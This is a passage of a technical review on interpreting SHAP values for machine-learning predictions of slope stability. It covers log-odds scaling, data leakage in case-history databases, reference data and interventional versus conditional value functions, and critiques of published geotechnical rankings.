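If a model predicts FS, its SHAP values are worth comparing with its error. The best model in *Prediction of safety factor for slope stability using machine learning models*, a study of 371 slopes, has a root-mean-square error of 0.12. A SHAP value of 0.03 may exactly describe a feature's contribution to that model's prediction, but it is small compared with the model's typical error.

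For an XGBoost classifier, SHAP values are usually in log-odds. A contribution of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and its effect on the probability depends on the starting point:

| Probability before | Probability after +1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points |

When a SHAP chart is in log-odds, an engineer cannot convert its bars to probabilities one at a time. Suppose two inputs each contribute +1 to a prediction that starts at 50%. The first one added raises the probability by 23 percentage points, to 73%, and the second by only 15, to 88%, although their SHAP values are equal. The engineer should add up the log-odds, including the starting value, and convert only the total.

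The scale also affects rankings by mean absolute SHAP value. In log-odds, a change in probability from 99% to 99.9% is as large as a change from 50% to 91%. An input that mainly moves probabilities already near 0 or 1 can therefore rank above one that determines the predicted class when the probability is near 50%.

The sign of a SHAP value depends on which outcome the model predicts. Ma and colleagues treat "stable" as the positive class, while *Interpretable and Calibrated XGBoost Framework for Risk-Informed Probabilistic Prediction of Slope Stability* (2025) predicts the probability of failure. High cohesion should have a positive SHAP value when the model predicts stability and a negative one when it predicts failure.

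The base value reflects the proportion of failures in the data. Failures make up 316 of the 627 rows, a far higher share than among slopes in general, because engineers have more reason to report a slope that failed than one that stayed stable. A model trained on these rows has a base value near 0 in log-odds. If only one slope in a hundred along a road fails, the base value should be −4.6. This correction lowers a predicted failure probability of 90% to about 8%, provided that the failed and stable slopes in the table are otherwise typical of those along the road. It doesn't change any input's SHAP value in log-odds, so the problem isn't visible in the bars of a SHAP plot.

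### Testing on slopes the model has not seen

SHAP divides a model's prediction among the inputs whether or not the prediction is accurate, so if a model predicts new slopes poorly, its SHAP values mostly describe patterns found only in the training data. Lin, Zheng and colleagues consider a model good enough to predict FS if its R², the share of the variance in FS that it accounts for, exceeds 0.4. At that level, its root-mean-square error is still 77% of the error from predicting the average FS for every slope.

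Accuracy estimates from small test sets are very uncertain. Lin and colleagues tested their chosen model on 22 slopes, and it classified 20 (91%) correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that accuracy is about 72% to 97%. They also used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 100% across the ten parts.

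Larger test sets narrow the interval, but only if their slopes are independent of the training slopes. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their rows to the training set and tested on the other 125. If a slope appears twice in the data and one copy lands in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set. If a slope has five copies, a copy in the test set has a 99.8% chance of having at least one match in the training set. This is data leakage, because the model can score well on those test slopes by memorizing the training data. The best model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random stable slope as safer than a random failed one, was 0.999 in training and 0.970 in testing. The test AUC would probably be lower if the split kept all copies of each slope together. A harder test would hold out every slope from one source paper or region.

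Accuracy also varies between studies that use 627 cases. Ma and colleagues report 90.4%, Ahmad and colleagues report 85.6%, and *Interpretable and Calibrated XGBoost Framework for Risk-Informed Probabilistic Prediction of Slope Stability* reports 80% for a model that satisfies physical constraints. These studies used different algorithms and may have split the data differently, so the figures do not show that constraints reduce accuracy on new slopes.

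Hyperparameters, the settings an analyst chooses before training, can limit what an explanation can show. Lin and colleagues tuned XGBoost with three search methods. Two of the resulting models averaged about 91% in cross-validation, while the third, which had 150 trees with one split each, averaged only 68%. A tree with one split uses only one input, so a sum of such trees cannot contain an interaction in log-odds. SHAP would show no interaction between friction and water for that model, even though the long-slope formula multiplies the two.

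Choosing the model settings that do best on the test slopes can inflate the reported accuracy. Ma and colleagues reduced this risk by ranking 8,208 models in cross-validation and testing only the top five.

Even a reliable accuracy figure does not show that a model has learned mechanics. Two of those five models each classified 113 of the 125 test slopes correctly. One misclassified ten failed slopes as stable and two stable slopes as failed, while the other misclassified two failed slopes as stable and ten stable slopes as failed. The two models treat borderline slopes very differently, and their explanations may differ too.

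A model can also make correct predictions by identifying which site the data came from. Rows 561 to 570 are ten stable slopes with cohesion close to 39 kPa, friction angles close to 30° and face angles of 45° to 60°, and they appear to come from one site. A tree ensemble can isolate this group by its unusual combination of soil properties and classify all ten correctly without learning anything general about steepness. If eight are in the training set and two in the test set, the model can classify those two correctly just because they resemble the other eight.

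### Which slopes to explain

Lin and colleagues computed their SHAP values on the training set. This gives more points to plot than a small test set and shows what the model learned from its data. But a flexible model tends to make overconfident predictions for slopes it trained on, including those with wrong labels, so the SHAP values for these slopes can be too large in log-odds. Held-out slopes better show how the model uses its inputs on new cases. SHAP does not need the recorded outcomes, so explaining held-out slopes does not compromise the test as long as the analyst does not adjust the model in response.

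A plot of SHAP values against cohesion for only 22 held-out slopes would have too few points to show a trend reliably. With ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst can explain each part of the data with the model that did not train on it, which gives one held-out explanation for every slope. Because the points then come from ten slightly different models with different base values, some of the scatter reflects differences between the models. To explain a prediction for a particular site, however, the engineer has to use the model that made it.

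### Facts to look for before the SHAP plots

A paper that explains a slope model should state the following:

- the source of every row, and how many distinct slopes remain after merging rounded and rescaled copies
- the minimum and maximum of each input, which take a minute to check and would have exposed the 52 rescaled rows
- whether the outcomes are field observations or calculations, and by which method
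- how the authors treated missing values and outliers, and how many rows they removed or altered
- the unit of the SHAP values, the outcome that counts as positive, and the share of failures in the training data
- the number of test slopes, the rule for splitting them from the training slopes, and the number of errors of each kind
- the model's settings, including tree depth, and the data that the authors used to choose them
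- whether the plots show training slopes or held-out ones

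## Choosing the reference data and handling correlated inputs

In the worked example, water pressure received about half of the credit for the low FS because the reference slope was dry. Suppose the reference slope keeps its stronger soil but has ru = 0.3, like the slope under study. Its FS is then 1.190, and the SHAP values become −0.231 for c, −0.128 for φ and 0 for ru. The slope under study has not changed, and its FS is still 0.831. A SHAP value answers the question "compared with what?", so it changes with the reference data:

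| Reference | FS of reference | c | φ | ru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger soil, dry | 1.675 | −0.231 | −0.170 | −0.443 |
| Stronger soil, ru = 0.3 | 1.190 | −0.231 | −0.128 | 0 |
| Both of these slopes, averaged | 1.432 | −0.231 | −0.149 | −0.221 |
| Same soil as the slope under study, dry | 1.231 | 0 | 0 | −0.400 |

Water has a SHAP value of zero in the second row because both slopes are equally wet, so water cannot explain the difference between them. It may still make both slopes less stable. An engineer in a wet valley who uses the neighbouring slopes as reference data will see small SHAP values for water on almost every slope.

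For the same reason, two inputs with identical roles in a model can receive different SHAP values if one is further from its average in the reference data. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree, arguing that an input at its average value contributes nothing to a prediction's departure from the average, so its SHAP value should be zero. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the reference data a fault only when researchers fail to report it or present one set of attributions as the only correct one.

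### All slopes, stable slopes or the design condition

If the reference data are all the training slopes, SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction for the database. This suits a study of the whole model, but the average may mean little to an engineer, because many databases mix soil with rock and contain far too many failures. Data errors also affect the comparison. In the 627-row table of Ma and colleagues, the 52 rescaled rows make up about a twelfth of the reference data, and when SHAP takes a unit weight from one of them to replace that of the slope under study, the value is 1 kN/m³ or less.

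When the reference data contain only stable slopes, SHAP explains why the model rates a slope as less stable than others that have stood, which is closer to what people ask after a failure. The base value rises from roughly even odds to a high probability of stability, so the SHAP values for a failed slope sum to a larger difference. However, stable slopes are not necessarily well designed, and some may have an FS barely above 1.

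The design condition is a single reference slope with the strengths and water pressure that the designer assumed. SHAP then divides the drop in FS from its design value among the inputs that differ from those assumptions. In the last row of the table, the soil is as expected but the drains have failed, so SHAP attributes the whole −0.400 to ru. If the soil had also tested weaker than assumed, SHAP would divide the loss between ru and the soil strengths.

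A slope with the average value of every input is a poor substitute for any of these. In a mixed database, it may be halfway between a clay bank and a rock face, and the model was probably not trained on anything like it.

### Two ways to fill in the unknown inputs

The value function determines how SHAP uses the reference slopes. For example, the reference set might contain four dry slopes without cohesion, for which FS = tanφ/tanβ. Two have φ = 30° and β = 20°, and two have φ = 40° and β = 30°, so the steeper slopes have the stronger soil. The slope to explain is one of the gentler pair, with an FS of 1.59. The average FS of all four is 1.52.

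Suppose that only φ = 30° is known. Interventional SHAP takes β from each of the four slopes in turn, calculates FS with φ = 30° each time, and averages the results. Two of the slopes give 1.59 and two give 1.00, for an average of 1.29. Conditional SHAP uses only slopes that have φ = 30°. Both of those have β = 20°, so the average is 1.59. Doing the same with β known gives the rest of the table:

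| Known inputs | Interventional average FS | Conditional average FS |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| φ = 30° | 1.29 | 1.59 |
| β = 20° | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| both | 1.59 | 1.59 |

The Shapley formula then gives −0.29 for φ and +0.36 for β under interventional SHAP. An engineer would recognise this as a slope with weak soil but a gentle angle. Under conditional SHAP, each angle receives +0.03. Either angle alone identifies the kind of slope, and slopes of that kind are slightly safer than average in these data, so even a low friction angle receives a small positive value.

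With more than two inputs, interventional SHAP usually takes the values of all the unknown inputs from the same reference slope. This keeps any correlation among them and breaks only their link with the known inputs. Kumar and colleagues note that an earlier method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws each unknown input separately, which also breaks the correlations among the unknown inputs.

Conditional SHAP is harder to compute, because real databases seldom contain several slopes with exactly the same friction angle. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, propose several ways to estimate the averages. One assumes that the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, which gives a simple formula for the conditional distributions. A second keeps the observed distribution of each input and uses the normal distribution only for the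 links between them. A third weights each training case by its similarity to the known inputs, without assuming normality. In their simulations, this weighting worked well when up to about three inputs were known. Beyond that, the normal-based methods did better, because few training cases resemble the one under study on that many inputs. They therefore recommend combining the two approaches. A slope table with a few hundred rows would run short of similar cases sooner, since each of their simulations had 2,000 training cases.

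### Credit for an input the model never reads

The difference between the methods is clearest when a model's output does not depend on one of its inputs. Let x1 be the friction angle and x2 the slope angle, both standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's output is x1, and the two angles have correlation ρ.

Interventional SHAP gives x2 nothing, as it does any unused input. For conditional SHAP, suppose that the average friction angle rises in a straight line with the slope angle, as it does if the two follow a joint normal distribution. The four values are then:

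- nothing known: 0
- only x1 known: x1
- only x2 known: ρx2, the average friction angle at that steepness
- both known: x1

Averaging over the two orders gives x2 a SHAP value of ½(ρx2 − 0) + ½(x1 − x1) = ρx2/2 and the friction angle a SHAP value of x1 − ρx2/2.

In one slope dataset, the correlation between slope angle and friction angle is 0.58. For a slope one standard deviation steeper than average, conditional SHAP would then assign +0.29 to steepness, even though the model never reads that input. If the slope's friction angle is average, the prediction is exactly average, and friction receives −0.29. If a higher output means a more stable slope, steepness appears to improve stability. The attribution reflects the tendency of steep slopes in the database to have strong soil, and does not measure the effect of steepening a given slope.

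Errors in the data can also create such credit. In Ma and colleagues' table, where the rescaled rows inflate the correlation to about 0.7, the figure would be 0.35.

TreeSHAP's path-dependent version would give x2 a value of zero here because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the trees contain no information about inputs outside the model. This version is often described as conditional, but even for inputs that the trees do use, it captures only part of the correlation, as in the small tree discussed earlier.

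Aas and colleagues simulated ten correlated inputs with skewed distributions and compared each method's estimates with the true conditional values. TreeSHAP had an average error of 1.181, almost the same as the 1.182 of KernelSHAP, which ignores the correlation between known and unknown inputs. Their best combined method had an error of 0.199. An analyst who wants conditional values should therefore use a method built to estimate them.

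The software's *feature_perturbation* option selects the version of TreeSHAP. Its default is "auto" in the current SHAP documentation, but in an older edition it was "interventional" when the user supplied reference data.

### Slopes and soils that do not exist

Interventional SHAP has the opposite fault. It calculates each input's contribution by combining values from different slopes, and some of the combinations are impossible. Suppose one reference slope is gentle and has ru = 0.5, and the slope under study has β = 50° and φ = 30°. Combining that ru with the steep slope makes the friction term of the long-slope formula −0.10, as though friction were pulling the soil downhill. Someone might notice that absurd value, but the error is harder to spot with a tree ensemble, which returns an ordinary-looking FS from whichever leaves the combination reaches.

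Soil properties are also correlated. Denser soil is heavier and usually stronger, so unit weight tends to rise with strength. Cohesion and friction angle are often negatively correlated, because engineers fit both to the same strength tests, and a steeper line through scattered results gives a higher friction angle but a lower cohesion. Combining the cohesion of a stiff clay with the friction angle of a dense sand gives a soil stronger than either.

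Some inputs are related by an exact formula. The void ratio e is the volume of the pores divided by the volume of the solid grains, and the water content w is the mass of the water divided by the mass of the grains. Water fills a fraction wG/e of the pores, where G is the density of the grains relative to water, usually about 2.7. A soft saturated clay with e = 1.6 has a water content of 59%. If that water content were combined with a denser soil's void ratio of 0.6, the water would take up 2.7 times the available pore space.

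Saito, Otake and colleagues (2026) use inputs of this kind in *TabPFN Extensions for Interpretable Geotechnical Modelling*. TabPFN is pretrained on artificial tables and makes predictions for a new table without further training. They gave it data on 2,766 soil specimens and used it to predict missing mechanical properties, such as strength and compressibility, for 20 others. The inputs included the degree of saturation, unit weight, void ratio and water content. For a known grain density, any two of these determine the other two, so a method that changes them one at a time will mostly evaluate soils that cannot exist.

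For each of the five mechanical properties, the input with the largest mean absolute SHAP value was another mechanical property. Stiffness ranked first in predicting undrained shear strength, and undrained shear strength ranked first in predicting stiffness. Compressibility and the rate of consolidation also ranked first in predicting each other. Saito and colleagues read these attributions as associations, not causes. This is sensible, because two properties cannot each be the main cause of the other. Where a mechanical property was missing, they filled it in with TabPFN's estimate before computing the SHAP values. Some of the importance attributed to stiffness may therefore belong to the water content and other basic properties from which TabPFN estimated it.

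Analysts can create exact links between inputs by adding one calculated from the others. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with two inputs and a third that is their product. The equivalent for a slope would be to add the ratio γH/c as a seventh input, alongside γ, H and c. Interventional SHAP would then pair the height of one slope with the ratio of another, and the explanation would depend on how the model extrapolates to cases where the ratio does not match γ, H and c.

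Extrapolation can greatly change an explanation. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial combinations that KernelSHAP generates, which made the explanations look fair. Nobody is likely to do this to a slope model on purpose, but ordinary training also does nothing to control a model's predictions for impossible slopes.

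### The dispute over which is right

Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional SHAP by distinguishing the properties of a real object from the numbers a user enters into a model. Friction angle and steepness may be related in the ground, but each number can be changed on its own in the model, and the numbers alone cause the output. To find the effect of one number, one should therefore set it and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, which requires no knowledge of how the real properties influence one another. "Interventional" thus refers only to changing a number in the model, not to changing the slope itself.

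One objection to conditional SHAP is that it gives credit to inputs the model doesn't use. For example, if a model uses only x1 but x2 always equals x1, conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between them.

Aas and colleagues follow Lundberg and Lee in taking the conditional average as the correct definition. They treat assuming independent inputs as an approximation that can make explanations badly wrong. When they applied their combined method to a 28-input model of mortgage default, the results agreed closely with KernelSHAP for inputs that were nearly independent of the rest and differed widely for the others.

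Both groups ran simulations and each found its own method more accurate, but they measured accuracy against different targets. Aas and colleagues calculated errors from the true conditional values. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined the correct attribution as an input's coefficient times the input's distance from its average, which is the interventional value. The simulations show how well each method computes its own target, but not which target an engineer should use.

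Kumar and colleagues find serious problems with both. Interventional SHAP relies on unrealistic cases, while conditional SHAP needs a model of how all the inputs are related, which for M inputs means up to 2^M distributions. Conditional values also depend on which inputs the analyst includes. Suppose the worked example recorded water pressure twice, once as ru and once as the height of the water table, and that either one reveals the other. The Shapley formula averages over the orders in which inputs can be added, and information about water would now enter earlier on average. The SHAP value of φ would change from −0.170 to −0.156, and the combined value for water from −0.443 to −0.457, even though the slope, its FS and the physics are the same. Kumar and colleagues conclude that people should avoid Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

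Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each method suits a different purpose. Their first example is a bank that refuses a loan. They trained a model to predict default, then replaced each applicant's highest-ranked inputs, one after another, with average values. Rankings from interventional SHAP reduced the predicted risk much faster than rankings from the other method. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because the interventional value is the change in output from setting an input to its average. The result still shows that interventional SHAP suits the applicant's question, which is about the bank's model.

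Their second case is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They simulated the response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered, and fitted a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than interventional SHAP did, because it shared credit with correlated genes that the model had left out. With a different linear model, which keeps more of the correlated genes, interventional SHAP shared the credit too, so some of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. A tree trained on the four slopes above would need to split on only one of the two angles, and interventional SHAP would give all the credit to the angle it used.

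Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* that an input can have a low SHAP value despite a strong association with the outcome, because a correlated input has already supplied the same information.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third value function, the average prediction if someone actively set the known inputs, including the indirect effects on the other inputs. If a model uses ru but ignores rainfall, and both are in the table, interventional SHAP gives rainfall zero attribution. The causal version gives it credit because rain raises the water pressure. Steepness would still get zero in the x1 and x2 example, because cutting a slope steeper does not make its soil stronger. This is close to how engineers think, but the analyst must supply the causal relations, and errors in them carry over to the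 attributions.

### A checklist for reporting the choice

Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tables of data, with a discussion of conditional values where the correlation is structural, as when one column is a function of another. They also propose a ten-item reporting checklist. Applied to a slope model, it would ask for the following:

| Item | What a slope study would report |
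|---|---|
| Model and output | The type of model, its training data, and whether the SHAP values explain FS, log-odds or probability |
| Inputs and display | How the inputs are defined and grouped, and whether charts show signed or absolute values |
| Reference data | Which slopes, and how many |
| Value function | Interventional, conditional or a single reference slope |
| Calculation | All 64 subsets, TreeSHAP or a sample |
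| Properties | Which guarantees hold, such as zero credit for an unused input |
| Approximation | Sample size, random seed and estimated error |
| Sanity check | Whether the explanation changes when the analyst scrambles the model's parameters or the training outcomes |
| Quality measures | At least one test of agreement with the model and one of stability |
| Known problems | Which inputs are correlated, and how this may affect the values |

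Sarpong and Commey offer this as a proposal, not an agreed standard. For a model with six inputs, most rows take one sentence each. The reference data and value function matter most here, because without them nobody can reproduce the attributions or tell what comparison the attributions represent.

### Matching the method to the question

| Engineering question | Reference data | Value function |
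|---|---|---|
| Why does the model rate this slope below others on the same road? | The other slopes on the road | Interventional |
| Which differences from the design account for the lower FS? | The design condition | Single reference slope |
| Which measurements carry information about stability in this region? | A representative sample of the region's slopes | Conditional |
| Could the model be using its inputs to recognise a site? | The training slopes, with the site added as an input | Conditional |

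Interventional SHAP is the better default because most engineers who question a prediction want to know how the model used their inputs. Before relying on it, they should check how many of the mixed slopes break a known limit, such as having a saturation above 100%. A narrower reference set, such as only clay slopes when explaining a clay slope, will usually reduce the number of such violations.

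Conditional SHAP suits the last two questions because they are about correlation. For the question about sites, it can assign credit to the site even though the site is not a model input. Chen and colleagues note that it can help detect bias in the same way, but that a simple correlation analysis can also find inputs that stand in for an omitted variable.

### Grouping correlated inputs

Treating linked inputs as a single group reduces many of these difficulties. If interventional SHAP always replaces saturation, unit weight, void ratio and water content together, it never combines the water content of one soil with the void ratio of another. If the groups are also independent of one another, interventional and conditional SHAP give the same values for them.

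*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, recommends reporting by group. They tested SHAP and three other explanation methods on generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model, compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true weights, and repeated the test 500 times. The rankings agreed almost perfectly when the inputs were independent. When the inputs were correlated, with a median correlation of only about 0.2, the typical rank agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and it was negative in some runs.

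The test does not isolate SHAP, because the true weights describe how the data arose and a fitted model may have learned different ones. It still gives good reason not to read a SHAP ranking as a ranking of physical causes. Cickovic and Serafino also dismiss conditional SHAP because it takes too much computation for routine use, but that objection is weaker for six inputs than for their 50.

To calculate a group's value, Aas and colleagues compute a SHAP value for each input and add them up. Alternatively, the whole group can enter the Shapley formula as a single input. In the example with two records of water pressure, adding the separate values gives −0.457, while a single water input gives −0.443, the same as before the duplicate column was added. The single input is therefore safer when two columns measure the same thing.

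Conditional SHAP and KernelSHAP can still give conflicting results after inputs are grouped. Aas and colleagues sorted the 28 inputs of their mortgage model into 12 groups based on their correlations. For one borrower, the group that raised the predicted risk the most under conditional SHAP lowered it the most under KernelSHAP.

Grouping also discards detail. In the four-slope example, combining φ and β gives +0.07 under both methods, which hides that a gentle angle is making up for weak soil. Grouping by correlation alone would combine these two inputs in many slope databases, although φ describes the ground and β is something a designer can change. For the six usual inputs, a more useful division is soil (c, φ and γ), geometry (β and H) and water (ru). This division leaves φ and β correlated across groups, so a study that uses it should still report that correlation.

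## Reading the plots and what studies report about the inputs

Computing SHAP values for a set of slopes produces a table with one row for each slope and one column for each input. A waterfall plot shows a single row. A ranking orders the inputs by the average absolute value in each column, a beeswarm plot shows every value in the table, and a dependence plot shows one column against the values of that input.

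### Waterfall plots

A waterfall plot starts at the base value, adds a bar for each input and ends at the prediction. The software sorts the bars by length, so their order does not show the order of events in the ground.

Pistolesi, Baldassini and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI models*, give waterfall plots for the SAFE-LAND surrogates, which reproduce simulations of slopes under rainfall. Two of the plots come from random forests with four inputs and a base value of 1.470:

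| Input | Slope A | SHAP value | Slope B | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock depth, downstream | 10 m | −0.254 | 97.3 m | −0.518 |
| Initial depth of the water table | 10 m | −0.028 | 0 m | −0.479 |
| Undrained strength | 0 | −0.225 | 0 | −0.238 |
| Friction angle | 25° | −0.010 | 25° | +0.001 |
| Predicted FS | | 0.953 | | 0.237 |

The predictions differ by about 0.72, of which 0.45 comes from the water table and 0.26 from the bedrock.

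The bars for undrained strength, which is the strength of soil that fails too quickly for water to escape, show the type of analysis, not that the soil is weak. Both slopes have a friction angle, which in these simulations means that the soil drains, so the zero for undrained strength apparently just fills an unused column. Other slopes in the dataset have undrained strengths of 25 to 325 kPa, and compared with those, a zero lowers the predicted FS by more than 0.2.

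The more common mistake is to read a bar as the benefit of a repair, although the two differed for water in the worked example. The water bar for slope A is also far smaller than the average error of about 0.2 for boosted models trained on the same SAFE-LAND data.

### Rankings by mean absolute SHAP value

The usual ranking averages the size of an input's SHAP values over n slopes:

I_i = (1/n) Σ |a_i|

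*Synergising Local Geo-Environmental Characteristics with Spatial Context for Enhancing Landslide Susceptibility Mapping* (2026) defines the bars as mean absolute SHAP values, while *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023) describes them simply as mean SHAP values. The absolute value is essential because positive and negative SHAP values can cancel when averaged. If the same slopes serve as both the reference data and the slopes to explain, the interventional SHAP values for every input average exactly zero, since each pair of slopes contributes equal and opposite amounts.

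Taking the absolute value of the SHAP values discards their direction, so a ranking cannot show whether an input makes slopes safer. The ranking also describes a whole database, so an input near the bottom can still dominate the prediction for a particular slope.

In the abstract of *Study of the optimal parameters on the stability*, a doctoral thesis on high road embankments, Djabri (2026) reports SHAP importances of 47.7% for cohesion, 31.1% for friction angle and 6.6% for height. In the body of the thesis, these figures appear as the model's feature importance, and the SHAP plot has a different order: height, cohesion, unit weight, friction angle. Height therefore ranks third by feature importance but first by SHAP. Even if SHAP had produced the 47.7%, it would be cohesion's share of the average departures from the base value, and would not mean that cohesion supplies about half of the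 FS.

### Beeswarm plots

A beeswarm plot has a row for each input, and each row has a dot for each slope. A dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the value of the input, by default red for high and blue for low. If the model predicts FS, the row for cohesion should have red dots on the right and blue dots on the left.

*SHapley Additive exPlanations (SHAP) for Landslide Susceptibility Models* (Al-Najjar, Kalantar and colleagues, 2025) confuses the plot's two scales. It describes red dots as high SHAP values and blue dots as low ones, but colour shows the value of the input, while horizontal position shows the SHAP value. The paper concludes that higher ground in Bhutan is more susceptible to landslides, which holds for its model only if the red dots for elevation lie to the right of zero.

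What a dot's colour means also depends on how the dataset records the input. Pistolesi and colleagues write that higher values of the initial water table reduce the predicted stability. This is correct for the height of the water table, but their column records its depth below the ground, so red dots in the water-table row are slopes with deep water. In the table above, the large negative SHAP value goes with a depth of zero.

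A few extreme dots can determine the order of the rows. The FS values in the SAFE-LAND data run up to about 14, and the beeswarm axis for the random forest extends from −2 to +8. Slopes far to the right raise an input's average, even though the difference between an FS of 5 and one of 12 doesn't matter in practice. An analyst can avoid this by ranking the inputs again using only slopes with a predicted FS below 2.

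### Dependence plots

A dependence plot has a dot for each slope, with the value of one input on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. It shows how the effect changes as the input increases, such as whether the benefit of cohesion levels off.

Dots with the same input value often lie at different heights, because that input's effect depends on other inputs. In the long-slope formula with β = 25° and γ = 19 kN/m³, an extra 10 kPa of cohesion raises FS by 0.46 if the slip surface is 3 m deep, but by only 0.14 if it is 10 m deep. Colouring the dots by a second input helps identify the cause of the spread.

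Engineers are most tempted to use the point where the dots cross zero. Lin and colleagues treat it as the value at which a slope becomes critical. For their real slopes, they report critical values of 30 kPa for cohesion, 42° for slope angle and 20 m for height. When they replaced the recorded outcomes with calculated ones, these values changed to 18 kPa, 32° and 30 m.

A SHAP value of zero means only that the input does not move the prediction away from the base value. Consider dry slopes with β = 25°, φ = 30°, γ = 19 kN/m³ and a slip surface 3 m deep, which differ only in cohesion. Friction alone gives a factor of safety of 1.24, so all the slopes are stable even without cohesion, and there is no critical cohesion. The SHAP values still cross zero at the average cohesion of the reference slopes. The crossing would move from 10 kPa to 40 kPa if a different database raised that average by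 the same amount.

*Machine Learning Method Application to Detect Predisposing Factors to Open-Pit Landslides* (2025) derives "safety thresholds" from SHAP values for an iron mine in China. The same objection applies to these thresholds. To find a threshold for a particular slope, an engineer can vary one input, hold the others fixed, and find where the predicted FS falls to 1. This threshold is only as good as the model, but it marks the point of predicted failure.

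### What the published rankings have in common

The table below compares studies of individual slopes with studies of embankments, seepage and landslide-prone regions. The seepage study is *Explainable machine learning surrogate modeling for exit gradient prediction in hydraulic structures* (Rath, Zhu and Befus, 2025).

| Study | Data | Model | Target | Inputs, most important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
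| Lin and colleagues | 107 real slopes | XGBoost | Stable or failed | c, H, φ, β, ru, γ |
| *Interpretable and Calibrated XGBoost Framework for Risk-Informed Probabilistic Prediction of Slope Stability* | 627 case histories | XGBoost with monotone constraints | Probability of failure | φ, H and c about equal, β, γ, ru |
| Djabri | 1,176 simulated road embankments | Combination of four models | FS | H, c, γ, φ; foundation properties near zero |
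| Pistolesi and colleagues | Simulated slopes under rainfall | Random forest | FS | Undrained strength, bedrock depth, initial water table, φ |
| Rath and colleagues | 8,000 seepage simulations | XGBoost | Exit gradient | Anisotropy and relative depth of the cut-off wall lead |
| *Machine Learning Method Application to Detect Predisposing Factors to Open-Pit Landslides* | 1,403 slope units in one mine | LightGBM, another boosted tree ensemble | Landslide or none | Leading group: distance from rivers, height, profile curvature, rock structure, distance from faults |
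| Al-Najjar and colleagues | 269 landslides in Bhutan | Random forest | Landslide or none | Altitude first, with vegetation and terrain indices also high |

Soil strength and slope geometry rank high in all four models that predict the stability of individual slopes. Unit weight ranks last or next to last in the two studies of real slopes. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent datasets would be, because case-history databases share many of their slopes.

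The highest-ranked strength parameter is cohesion in the study of 107 slopes and friction angle in the study of 627. Studies also disagreed before SHAP was used in the field. Lin and colleagues cite one that put friction angle first and another that emphasised cohesion and height. Water ranks fifth of six inputs in one case-history study and last in the other, although raising ru to 0.31 was enough to bring the first example slope in this reference to failure.

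### How the range of the data changes a ranking

Rankings can differ even when every model has learned the same mechanics, because the mean absolute SHAP value grows with how much an input varies in the data. The long-slope formula shows this with β = 25°, φ = 30°, γ = 19 kN/m³ and z = 3 m, the values used above. Only cohesion and ru vary:

FS = 1.24 + c/21.8 − 1.51 ru

The three databases below contain slopes that all obey this equation exactly:

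| Cohesion in the database | ru in the database | Mean absolute SHAP value, c | Mean absolute SHAP value, ru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 3 kPa, half 7 kPa | Half 0, half 0.3 | 0.092 | 0.226 |
| Half 3 kPa, half 7 kPa | 90% 0, 10% 0.3 | 0.092 | 0.081 |
| Half 0, half 10 kPa | 90% 0, 10% 0.3 | 0.229 | 0.081 |

Water ranks first in the first database and second in the other two. If a proportion p of the slopes is wet and wetting lowers FS by Δ, the mean absolute SHAP value for water is 2p(1 − p)Δ. This value is largest when half the slopes are wet and approaches zero when few are.

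The SHAP value for an individual wet slope changes in the opposite direction, from −0.226 in the first database to −0.407 in the second, because wet slopes are rarer there. Water can therefore rank low overall and still have a large effect on the few slopes where it is present, so a low rank is no reason to leave out drains.

The inputs in Lin and colleagues' data have very unequal ranges. Cohesion, for example, runs from 0 to 300 kPa, but its median is only 20 kPa. The next table shows the results of the long-slope formula when one input at a time varies over its full range and the others stay at their medians, assuming a slip surface 10 m deep. The formula is only a rough guide at the steepest angles.

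| Input | Range in the data | Change in FS over the range |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0–300 kPa | 3.40 |
| Slope angle | 16–59° | 1.58 |
| Friction angle | 0–45° | 1.21 |
| Pore-pressure ratio | 0–0.5 | 0.63 |
| Unit weight | 12–28.4 kN/m³ | 0.22 |

Cohesion is first and ru and γ are last, as in the published SHAP ranking. If the database had no cohesion values above 50 kPa, the change for cohesion would be 0.57 and cohesion would drop to fourth. These figures show how a few very cohesive slopes could put cohesion first, but they are not SHAP values, which depend on the whole distribution and not just its ends. The conventional calculation that Lin and colleagues compare with their ranking varies the inputs over the same ranges, so its results also depend on those ranges.

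Data from a single area can have the opposite problem, with an important input varying too little to rank high. *Efficient and Reliable Prediction of Dump Slope Stability in Mines* (Singh and Chakravarty, 2023) describes 1,620 profiles of waste heaps at Indian coal mines, with heights from 3 to 110 m but friction angles only from 24° to 26.9°. At the average slope angle of 23°, varying the friction angle across this range changes the FS of a long dry slope by 0.15, compared with 2.3 for a range of 0 to 45°. The study's importance analysis does not use SHAP, but a SHAP ranking for such data would probably place friction angle low, even though friction provides much of the resistance in every heap.

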